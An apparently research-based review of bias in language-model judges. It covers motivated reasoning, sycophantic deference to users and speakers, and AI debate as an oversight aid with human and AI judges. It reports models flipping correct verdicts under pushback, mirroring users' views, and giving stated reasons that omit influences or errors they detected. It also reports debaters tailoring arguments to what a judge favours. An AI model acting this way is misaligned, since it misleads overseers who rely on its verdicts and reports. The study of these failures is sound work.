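Psychologists can make people reason in a more partisan way by changing what they have at stake. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether the same methods work on models. They repeated four political experiments, originally run with 8,558 people, on ten models from five developers. Some prompts encouraged partisan reasoning, for example by saying that the respondent would later have to justify their party affiliation. Others encouraged accuracy by asking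 for an even-handed view or saying that the respondent would have to justify their opinion. The models then rated their support for policies on subjects such as energy, immigration and tax. In two of the experiments, they also rated the strength of arguments for and against the policies.

Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare models with people. Tau is 1 if two sets of results rank the experimental conditions in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For policy support, the models' average correlations with people ranged from −0.08 to 0.42. For argument strength, they were moderate in one experiment (0.23 to 0.52) and close to zero in the other. Asking some of the models to explain their answers didn't make them match people.

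Pate and colleagues call the models in this study "base" models, meaning that they had no assigned persona. Telling such a model that it will have to justify its party affiliation may have no effect because the model has no party. The study therefore shows that these prompts don't give models a human motive, but it doesn't show that models judge arguments fairly. A judge that always searched harder for faults in conservative arguments, regardless of any party information in the prompt, could produce the same low correlations. The experiments also didn't measure how much effort the models put into judging the arguments.

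Another problem is that missing answers could hide a bias, because whether some models answered depended on the information in the prompt. Only three of the ten models answered often enough for the researchers to analyse their opinions in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't answer often enough in any of them.

People's average support for a policy closely followed the difference between their ratings of the arguments for and against it, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two experiments. The link was weaker in every model that provided enough answers. The most consistent model, o3-mini, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66. A model can therefore rate one side's arguments as stronger without its support for the policy shifting as much as people's would.

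Models have behaved more like people in some studies that assigned them a persona. Pate and colleagues cite Dash and colleagues, who gave models a political affiliation or gender, and Cho and colleagues, who gave them an occupation and a goal. In both studies, the persona biased the models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. But when Pate and colleagues gave demographic personas to some of the models they tested in one experiment, the results still didn't match those of people.

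Bias is hard to interpret when a model has been given a persona. A model that is told to answer as a committed Republican and then attacks a Democratic argument may be following its instructions. Its response shows that it can imitate uneven scrutiny, presumably because its training data contains many examples, but a judge with no persona may not do the same.

### Whether written reasons record the search

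Counting objections and classifying reasons both rely on the assumption that what a judge writes reflects how it reached its verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, found that a judge's stated reasons can leave out an important influence. The researchers attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one answer from each pair. On explanatory questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned a label.

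A model's written reasons can leave out faults it found, as well as influences on its judgment. *ProReviewer* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing scientific papers, reports that the system sometimes recorded an error in its working log but left it out of the final review. Counting only the objections in the review would have underestimated how many errors the system had found.

A judge's mention of a fault is therefore better evidence of what it detected than its silence is. If a judge writes that a claim lacks evidence, it must have detected the fault by then, so the 88% figure from Zahraei and colleagues is fairly good evidence that the judges detected it. Their explanation for the high score, that the claim was true, is less trustworthy. If a judge raises no objection to a welcome argument, it may have found no fault, or found one and judged it not worth mentioning.

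Long reasoning can also mislead. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' written reasoning amplified their early commitments instead of correcting them. A long list of objections to an unwelcome argument might therefore just defend a verdict the model had already reached. Asking for reasons can also change the verdict. Zahraei and colleagues found that doing so increased the bias in 40% of conditions in the fact-checking, essay and debate tasks.

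Researchers can examine a judge's internal activations instead of relying on what it writes. Xu, Li and colleagues did this in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) for biases caused by superficial features such as an answer's length or its supposed author. They used activations to predict when a biasing feature would lower a judge's score. On three sets of questions that they hadn't used to build the predictor, it ranked an affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a predictor based on text. Nobody seems to have used this method to compare how judges process welcome and unwelcome arguments. The method would show that something had altered the score, but not necessarily whether the judge had searched harder for faults.

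### Planting the same flaw on both sides

A direct test would compare how often a judge finds the same flaw in arguments it agrees with and arguments it doesn't. It could work as follows:

1. Ask the judge for its view on many claims, each in a fresh conversation, and keep the ones on which it answers consistently.
2. Write matching arguments for and against each claim, and make a second copy of each with a flaw added. The flaw should be the same on both sides, such as a percentage that doesn't match the figures it comes from.
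3. Have people confirm that the flaws are equally easy to find on both sides.
4. Ask the judge to score each argument and explain the score, then record whether it mentions the flaw.
5. In new conversations, point out the flaw before asking for a score, and record how many points the judge deducts compared with the sound copy.

The fourth step measures how hard a judge looks for flaws, and the fifth measures how heavily it weighs them. The fifth is necessary because the flaws a judge finds on its own in welcome arguments may be unusually obvious, and it would deduct more for those.

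The following figures are invented. Three judges score flawed arguments out of ten, and each deducts points only for flaws it finds.

| Invented judge | Flaws found, welcome | Flaws found, unwelcome | Deduction per flaw found, welcome | Deduction per flaw found, unwelcome | Average deduction, welcome | Average deduction, unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
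| B | 60% | 60% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| C | 45% | 70% | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

All three judges deduct 1.2 points more from unwelcome arguments, so an experimenter who saw only the average scores couldn't tell them apart. The difference comes entirely from searching harder for judge A, entirely from weighting for judge B, and about half from each for judge C.

The three judges' biases would change in different ways in a debate where the opponent pointed out every flaw. Judge A would deduct three points from both sides, so its bias would disappear. Judge C's gap would shrink slightly, to one point. Judge B's gap would grow from 1.2 points to 2, because it would apply its unequal penalties to every flaw instead of 60% of them.

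The sound copies are needed to check for false alarms. Suppose judge A also objected to the corresponding sound passage in 10% of welcome arguments and 41% of unwelcome ones. Its sensitivity, *d′*, would then be about 0.75 for both kinds of argument. It would object more often when it disagreed, but would be no better at telling flawed passages from sound ones. This is a realistic possibility. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which concerns models that check software for security flaws, cites a study of eight models in which Shahriar and colleagues concluded that misleading context mainly changed how readily the models reported a flaw, rather than how well they could tell flawed code from sound code. One example of such context was a note that an earlier analysis had found the code safe.

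No published study appears to have tested whether a model judge looks harder for faults in arguments that contradict its own beliefs. The closest, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), varied who had supposedly written a paper, not what it concluded. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. In one paper, for example, a speed-up of 2.25 times in the results became 2.5 times in the abstract. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed the papers with no authors named, with authors from prestigious universities, or with authors from invented, obscure-sounding ones. The supposed affiliations made no reliable difference to the scores or to the share of errors the models found.

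That is mildly reassuring, but a model may have no view about an obscure university and a strong one about whether vaccines are safe. The models also found only 12.1% of the errors, so any uneven scrutiny would have been hard to see.

*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of belief. It measured whether models would reject false assumptions in a prompt. Models rejected them more often when the scenario was improbable, and the political distance between the German parties involved also affected their answers. But an improbable assumption is easier to recognise as false, so the models may not have looked any harder for faults. The planted-flaw test avoids this problem because the flaw is separate from the conclusion and equally wrong whichever side the argument supports.

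Low detection rates would be the main practical obstacle. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) found that inserting errors into a paper's logic had no significant effect on the reviews that models wrote. *ProReviewer* tested several systems on 115 of the altered papers, and the best found 27% of the errors. If a judge found 22% of flaws on one side and 27% on the other, an experimenter would need about 1,150 flawed arguments on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Stronger judges or easier flaws would raise the detection rates, but if a judge found nearly every flaw, there would again be little room for a difference to show.

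*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six reviewing systems and found that they caught noticeably different errors even when their overall detection rates were similar. One judge may easily catch a flaw that another almost always misses, so a test for uneven scrutiny has to include each flaw in both welcome and unwelcome arguments.

Telling a judge to look for errors could hide the effect altogether, because the judge may then search both sides thoroughly when it otherwise wouldn't. When Alharbi added an instruction to cross-check the paper, detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 found more flaws when asked to look for errors than when asked for a general review. The main test should therefore ask only for a score and an explanation, as a developer using the judge normally would.

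Experimenters could also keep the arguments fixed and change the judge. Zahraei and colleagues trained one version of a model on praise of an invented person, Soriel Anvik, and another on criticism of him. Both versions could read the same flawed arguments about his honesty. If each found more flaws in the arguments that contradicted its training, differences between the arguments couldn't explain the result.

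## Judges that favour the view a user has stated

A sycophantic judge gives an argument a higher score, or decides for its side, because the user agrees with its conclusion. Suppose a user says they support nuclear power and pastes in an essay defending it, and the judge gives it 9 out of 10. That score alone doesn't show whether the judge deferred to the user, already favoured nuclear power, or was given a good essay.

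### Separating the user's view from the model's

An experimenter can separate the two biases by independently varying whether the argument's conclusion agrees with the model's prior belief and whether it agrees with the user's stated view. The table shows how each bias would affect the score.

| | User agrees with the conclusion | User disagrees with the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Model agrees with the conclusion** | Both biases raise the score | Belief bias raises it, sycophancy lowers it |
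| **Model disagrees with the conclusion** | Belief bias lowers it, sycophancy raises it | Both biases lower the score |

The biases predict different judgements only when the model and the user disagree, so a test in which the model and the user always agree can't show which bias is affecting the judge.

A single claim can fill all four cells. The experimenter asks the judge for its view of nuclear power, writes equally good essays for and against nuclear power, and shows the judge each essay twice, once from a user who supports it and once from a user who opposes it. Suppose the judge favours nuclear power. It gives the supporting essay 8 when the user is a supporter and 6 when the user is an opponent, and it gives the opposing essay 3 for the supporter and 5 for the opponent. In these invented scores, agreeing with the judge adds three points and agreeing with the user adds two.

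The test also needs a user who states no view. Without one, the experimenter can't tell whether the judge rewards agreement, punishes disagreement or does both. The other users should state their views without giving reasons, because a judge may properly respond to a good reason. A bare opinion has no bearing on how well someone else's essay is argued, though an expert's opinion can be evidence when the judge has to decide what is true.

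### The same counterargument from a user or side by side

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models accept a counterargument more readily when a user sends it as a follow-up than when they compare both sides at once. They gave eight models 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five sets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Each model answered with written reasoning, and the researchers paired its answer with a different one from another model. In the follow-up version, the first model received the other's reasoning as a new user message and then chose a final answer. In the side-by-side version, it saw the question and both answers in one prompt and picked the more accurate one. The first answers were right about half the time, and whenever one was wrong, the counterargument was right.

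On average, models accepted the counterargument 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time when it was presented side by side. The gap was widest for Llama 3.3 70B (86.0% as a follow-up and 56.5% side by side). Only GPT-4o mini accepted the counterargument less often as a follow-up (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%). Kim and Khashabi also tried follow-ups that gave an answer with no reasons.

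| How the other answer arrived | Accepted overall | Accepted when the first answer was right | Accepted when the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Follow-up asking the model to assess a bare answer | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
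| "The answer should be C." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The follow-ups without reasons are the clearest evidence of sycophancy. "I think the answer is C" contains no more argument than a request to assess the answer C, yet it led models to accept C more than twice as often. "The answer should be C" had an even larger effect, but a model could take it as a correction from someone who has the answer key.

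Giving way more often reduced accuracy less than these figures might suggest, because many of the counterarguments were right. Assuming the models kept their first answers whenever they didn't give way, they ended up right about 62% of the time side by side, 61% after a follow-up with full reasoning and 59% after the flat assertion. In signal-detection terms, the average rates give a *d′* of about 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, so the user's message hardly changed how well models told right counterarguments from wrong ones. It mainly made them more willing to accept any counterargument, as the criterion fell from 0.2 to −0.2 and then to −1.1. These figures are rough because they pool eight quite different models.

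The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the user's view, because a follow-up also comes after the first answer and suggests that something was wrong with it. In the version with full reasoning, the user never endorsed the counterargument. Every counterargument also contradicted what the model had just said, so the experiment covers only cases in which the user agrees with an argument and the model doesn't.

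More recent models still change their verdicts under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic. Trivial changes, such as asking again, altered 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Scripted pushback altered 25–71%, and an AI persuader that adapted its arguments over ten turns altered 62–91%. The researchers had chosen items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates would probably be lower for clearer cases.

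In *Jagged Judges*, most of the changes judges made to their verdicts after pushback were for the worse. The study's design partly explains this, since the pushback always opposed the judge's first verdict, and a judge that is usually right will mostly be challenged on correct verdicts. Users also push back in this one-sided way when they argue only with the verdicts they dislike.

### Asking whether a speaker is right

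A judge may defer to someone in the text it is judging, even if its own user has stated no view. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, used 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. In the factual version, they asked the model whether a statement was correct, for example that "yes" is the correct answer to whether people really went to the moon in 1969. In the conversational version, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the answer, and the model had to say whether Speaker 2 was correct. The table shows how often each model was right.

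| Model | True statement | Correct speaker | False statement | Incorrect speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% | 75.1% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% | 75.4% | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 37.0% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 25.7% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

The first three models agreed with speakers more than with statements, whether the speaker was right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B was slightly more critical of speakers than of statements. GPT-4o mini's average accuracy barely moved, from 70.2% to 71.2%, because its gains on correct speakers offset its losses on incorrect ones. For each of the first three models, *d′* was almost the same in both versions, so, as with the follow-ups, the change was in the criterion rather than in sensitivity.

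Deference may not be the whole explanation, because the two questions differ slightly in meaning. Calling something "the correct answer" implies that it is the only one, whereas a speaker can be correct by giving one of several acceptable answers. A model sensitive to this difference would agree with correct speakers more often, but the difference does not easily explain why it would also agree more with someone who denies the moon landing.

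Rabbani and colleagues then told the models, "The previous answer is incorrect. Reevaluate", without giving any evidence. They challenged only correct answers, so accuracy could only fall, but GPT-4o mini changed most of its correct verdicts. Its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 5.9% on true statements and from 75.1% to 25.4% on correct speakers.

*DialDefer*, a follow-up by Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), extended the comparison to 3,244 items on subjects including medicine, mathematics and personal advice. Its deference score adds the increase in how often a model agrees with correct speakers to the increase in how often it agrees with incorrect ones. The score was 33.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 29.5 for Gemma 3 12B, 9.0 for GPT-4o mini and −1.1 for GPT-4o, while average accuracy changed by no more than two points for any model.

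GPT-4o's overall score was near zero, but it shifted strongly in both directions on individual datasets. It scored −53 on graduate-level science, where it became much more sceptical of speakers, and 58 on 280 real quarrels from a Reddit forum. The forum figure is less certain because the answer key assumed that the other person was overreacting whenever readers thought the poster was not. Even so, a judge tested only on science questions could behave very differently when it settles a personal dispute.

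*DialDefer* also reports that switching the speaker's label between human and AI changed the deference score by 17.7 points, while demographic labels made little difference. Rabbani and colleagues suggest that models treat disagreeing with a person as worse than disagreeing with an AI. If so, a judge may defer less to AI debaters than to the people it works for.

### Holding a position or mirroring the user

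An experimenter can test whether a model has its own view on a contested question by varying the user's stance. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user discuss 38 topics with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. The user supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided, and each conversation lasted five turns. They classified an assistant as having a position if it reached the same verdict with all three users, and as mirroring if it sided with both the supporter and the opponent.

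The median assistant mirrored users' views on 50% of topics when they asked for its opinion, and on 79% when they argued their side without asking for one. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 21% to 87%, and GPT-5.4 from 55% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 24% to 37%, Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8%, and Kimi K2 fell from 32% to 24%. These differences suggest that mirroring depends on how developers train a model.

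Some of the mirroring may be ordinary persuasion, since a user who argues for five turns gives reasons for only one side. But some assistants also yielded to users on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where five turns of argument shouldn't outweigh the evidence.

A user's identity can change a model's replies even when the user expresses no opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items about policy, each with evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts described the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, some included a first-person opinion without an identity, and some had both. A panel of three models, including two of the 13 tested, scored each reply from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

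Every model shifted towards the view it associated with the user's identity. The difference between the shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning identities was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When users stated an opinion, Llama 3.3 70B moved 10.3 points towards it, while Kimi-K2.5 moved 5.2 points away. Across the 13 models, susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to stated opinions had a rank correlation of −0.76. Testing only with stated opinions would therefore have made Kimi-K2.5 appear resistant to user influence.

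When users gave both an identity and an opinion, the shift was close to the larger of the shifts that each produced alone. When the two conflicted, the models sometimes shifted towards the identity. After a user in the Committed Conservatives group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost seven points to the right. A judge that can see a user's profile could therefore favour the views typical of people like that user, even when the user has said the opposite.

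Information about the user also affected which evidence the replies included. One side's facts or arguments were missing from 9% of replies when no information about the user was given, 20% when an identity was given and 28% when an opinion was given. A judge that behaved the same way would scrutinise the two sides unevenly in the user's favour.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona. The persona changed the models' starting positions but had almost no effect on how far users then moved them. To the extent that a persona resembles a belief, having a belief doesn't seem to protect a model from sycophancy.

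These models, though, were prompted to write commentary for a user with the stated background. A writer might reasonably address such a reader's concerns, but a judge asked to score an argument has less reason to do so.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning users

The experiment closest to the two-by-two test found that the position and the user both affected whether models accepted an argument. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), simulated users argued with four Qwen and Llama models about 62 political propositions. Users of every political orientation argued for both the progressive and the conservative position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it gives the state too much power. The table shows how often the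 models accepted the user's argument by the fifth turn.

| User | Arguing for the progressive position | Arguing for the conservative position |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |

The odds of acceptance were about seven times as high for the progressive position, whichever user was arguing. They were also nearly five times as high for the left-wing user as for the radical right-wing user, regardless of position. The two effects therefore seem to add up, with neither changing the strength of the other. The gap between left-wing and ordinary right-wing users was smaller, at 13.6 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

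Sycophancy alone can't explain this pattern. Every user agreed with the argument they were making, so a model that deferred to its user would have accepted all the arguments equally often. The preference for progressive positions looks like belief bias. The preference for left-wing users might be belief bias too, because they gave different reasons from the other users. A model that gives more weight to the burden on workers than to the power of the state would find the left-wing case against the tax stronger, whoever made it. To isolate the effect of a user's political label, the researchers would have to give identical arguments to users with different labels.

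The same order appeared when two users argued against each other in one conversation. Elbouanani and colleagues replayed debates from Debate.org, and the models preferred left-wing participants in 61% of eligible comparisons and right-wing ones in 33%. Left-wing participants may have argued better, but the people who voted on the original debates spread their votes more evenly across the political spectrum. The models picked the same winner as those voters only 57% of the time.

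Further training could remove the preference. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, which leans further right. The gap in acceptance between left-wing and right-wing users was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. For Qwen3-32B, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. Like the case of the invented Soriel Anvik, this result is direct evidence that the text a model is trained on affects which arguments it accepts.

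### Taking part and looking on

If models defer because they are taking part in the conversation, they should be harder to persuade when they only observe it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. Each pair had one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models judged the replies, first while playing the poster and then as outside observers predicting the poster's reaction.

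All eight models judged fewer replies persuasive as observers than when they played the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed most. As the poster, 37.6% of its judgments were false acceptances (accepting replies that had failed in reality) and 8.0% were missed successes. As an observer, it had 8.6% false acceptances and 38.2% missed successes. Its total error rate hardly changed, so observing made it stricter but no more accurate.

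Chen and colleagues link the difference to sycophancy, since a model playing the poster has to face the argument directly. But the model's task also differs between the two versions. An observer has to predict what a stranger will do, and strangers on the internet rarely admit to changing their minds. The result supports giving judges an observer's role only if the aim is to make them harder to persuade, and this also makes them less likely to accept a good argument.

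### A case where biased users made little difference

A user's bias does not always carry over to the model. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models on scenarios designed to reveal nine biases, including confirmation bias. The models made decisions after no user message, after a neutral one, or after one in which the user's reasoning showed one of the nine biases. The models' confirmation bias barely changed, whichever bias the user had shown. Models also did not tend to adopt the particular bias in the user's message.

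This result conflicts with the others less than it appears to. The users displayed a biased way of thinking but didn't ask the model to agree with a conclusion, and a model can adopt a user's conclusion without copying how the user reached it. The researchers also measured the size of each bias but not its direction, so a model that switched to favouring the other option just as strongly would seem not to have changed. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also fairly old by 2026.

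When Weerasekara and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the nine biases was 0.350 with no user message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. Both kinds of message made the model more biased, and the neutral message had the larger effect. Without the neutral condition, they would have attributed the increase to the user's bias. Tests of sycophancy should include the same control, since a judge's scores may change just because the user has said something.

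### What sycophancy does to a debate

A debate partly protects a judge from favouring the user's view, because the judge sees both sides together, as in Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side version, and the debaters are not its users. But if the prompt states the user's view, or includes a profile from which the judge can guess it, the debater arguing for that view starts with an advantage unrelated to the arguments.

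An experimenter who measures only overall accuracy could easily miss the harm done by telling a judge the user's view. Suppose the debater with the true answer wins 75% of debates (odds of 3 to 1) when the judge doesn't know the user's view. Suppose also that the user is right 70% of the time, and that telling the judge the user's view multiplies the odds for the user's side by four. The truthful debater then wins 92% of debates when the user is right and 43% when the user is wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 77%, so telling the judge appears to help, but the judge now does worse than chance when the user is wrong, which is when people most need a debate.

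This advantage also affects the debaters. If they can identify or guess what the judge or its user thinks, rewarding them for winning encourages them to argue for that view whether or not it is true. When Carro and colleagues let models choose a side, the models tended to pick the one that suited the judge's assigned persona over the one they believed. If both debaters do this, the judge sees no case for the other side.

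Debaters who are assigned a side can still choose reasons to suit the judge. In the experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues, the models accepted conservative conclusions more than three times as often when the arguments came from left-wing users as when they came from radical right-wing ones. A debater could similarly present a true but unwelcome answer in terms the judge will accept, which would help correct the judge's beliefs. A debater with a false answer could do the same, and its opponent would then have to expose the faults in an argument the judge already likes.

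## Debates before human and AI judges who start with opposed beliefs

Debate supplies objections that a judge would not have looked for, but it corrects uneven scrutiny only if the judge weighs them fairly, which the format does not guarantee. For example, when the judges that Zahraei and colleagues studied excused the lack of evidence for a claim they favored, an opponent who pointed out the gap would have told them nothing new.

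The case for debate can be tested. If it is right, judges who start with true beliefs and judges who start with false ones should move closer together after watching the same debates, mainly because those with false beliefs become more accurate.

### Why the first answer matters

Accuracy after a debate can't test that prediction on its own, since a judge who already knew the answer will probably be right whatever the debaters say. Experimenters therefore need to ask for the judge's answer before the debate as well. If *a* is the share of questions the judge gets right beforehand, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the debate corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the debate overturns, then

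change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *r*

If debate corrects 40% of a judge's wrong answers and overturns 10% of its right ones, a judge that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 5, although both respond to debate in the same way. The change in accuracy is a better measure than final accuracy, but the rates of correction and overturning are more informative about the judge.

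Testing whether a debate changed judges' answers also requires a comparison group, because some people will switch answers if simply asked twice. A group that starts below 50% accuracy on two-choice questions will tend to improve if some members guess again. The two main studies of judges with opposed beliefs compared debate with consultancy, but neither included a group that answered twice without reading any arguments.

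### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones as judges. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers or a single copy arguing for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. The copies could cite sources, and the judges could ask them questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

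| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points from their first answers. The paper's headline figures compare final accuracy, on which debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones. The advantage was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptical judges more accurate.

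Among mainstream judges, debate and consultancy each corrected a little over 40% of wrong answers, but debate overturned only 13% of right answers, compared with 36% for consultancy. Across both groups, debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that people had given with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those they had given with high confidence.

The consultancy sessions show how people treat arguments for and against their own first answer when they have no opposing debater to help them. The table shows how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in each case.

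| The consultant argued | When the consultant was right | When the consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| For the judge's first answer | 89.6% | 81.1% |
| Against the judge's first answer | 74.7% | 50.7% |

People accepted welcome arguments, those that supported what they already believed, more often than unwelcome ones, but they were worse at telling good ones from bad. Their acceptance of welcome arguments differed by only 8.5 points depending on whether the consultant was right, compared with 24 points for unwelcome arguments. Among mainstream judges, the difference for welcome arguments was half a point. Uneven scrutiny would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive. The same 68 people took part in all the sessions. Also, a false argument can be welcome only if the judge is already wrong about the claim, so the claims with false welcome arguments may have been harder.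 If the pattern is real, it explains why an opponent helps, since a judge in a debate never hears a welcome argument unchallenged.

The results show that debate can help people with opposed outlooks equally, but the study is less informative about whether debate corrects false beliefs. Sceptical and mainstream judges started out almost equally accurate on these claims, so the results don't show what happens when one group's outlook leads it to the wrong answer.

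Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. They gave GPT-4o personas based on the human participants' age, education, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other details. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, Qwen2.5-7B 70.7% and people 70.1%. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI. But these figures only measure accuracy after the debate, so they don't show how much the debate improved the judges' accuracy.

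In debates, GPT-4o judges with personas reached the same verdicts as the corresponding people 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for judges without personas. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 78% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The personas seem to have made GPT-4o more accurate without making it much more like the people it was imitating, and it isn't clear why.

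### Unfamiliar science and false starting beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed the second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, so that some judges started out wrong. They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. For each, they wrote a true general statement and a false one, then ten narrower questions whose answers tend to follow from the general view. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably reject the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and find it easier to believe that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up.

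Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike the debaters in the COVID-19 study, they had no special access to sources. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from one session to the next.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| True general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
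| False general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and overturned 11% of right ones. People with false beliefs improved most, as the argument for debate predicts, although they were still right less than half the time. Guessing again can't explain the whole result, because it would have made people with true beliefs less accurate, and they became more accurate. Consultancy didn't make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

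The 16.3-point gain is probably an overestimate, since the debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group. Carro and colleagues had two other groups who read debates and answered individually before a group discussion. These groups' accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither rise was statistically reliable. The average gain across the three groups is about ten points, close to the seven that Rahman and colleagues found.

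The results for AI judges were much less consistent. A prompt gave each model either the true or the false general belief, and the model then answered the narrower question before and after the debate. The table compares people with three of the five commercial models. The last two columns show how many points more accurate judges with true beliefs were than judges with false ones.

| Judge | True belief, before → after | False belief, before → after | Gap before | Gap after |
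|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 42 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 70 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 | 80 |

(The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with true beliefs follow from the published averages.)

Debate narrowed the gap for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro but widened it for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. Copies of each of these last two models that started with opposite beliefs moved further apart after reading the same debates, which is what Lord and colleagues thought had happened to their students. The two models not shown, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, became more accurate whichever belief they started with.

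Claude Sonnet 4 was easier to persuade in consultancy than in debate. In consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with false ones. One possible reason is that a debate always includes a competent case for the judge's assigned belief, which a biased judge can use to justify keeping its answer, whereas half of the consultancies include only the case against that belief.

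### A belief or an instruction

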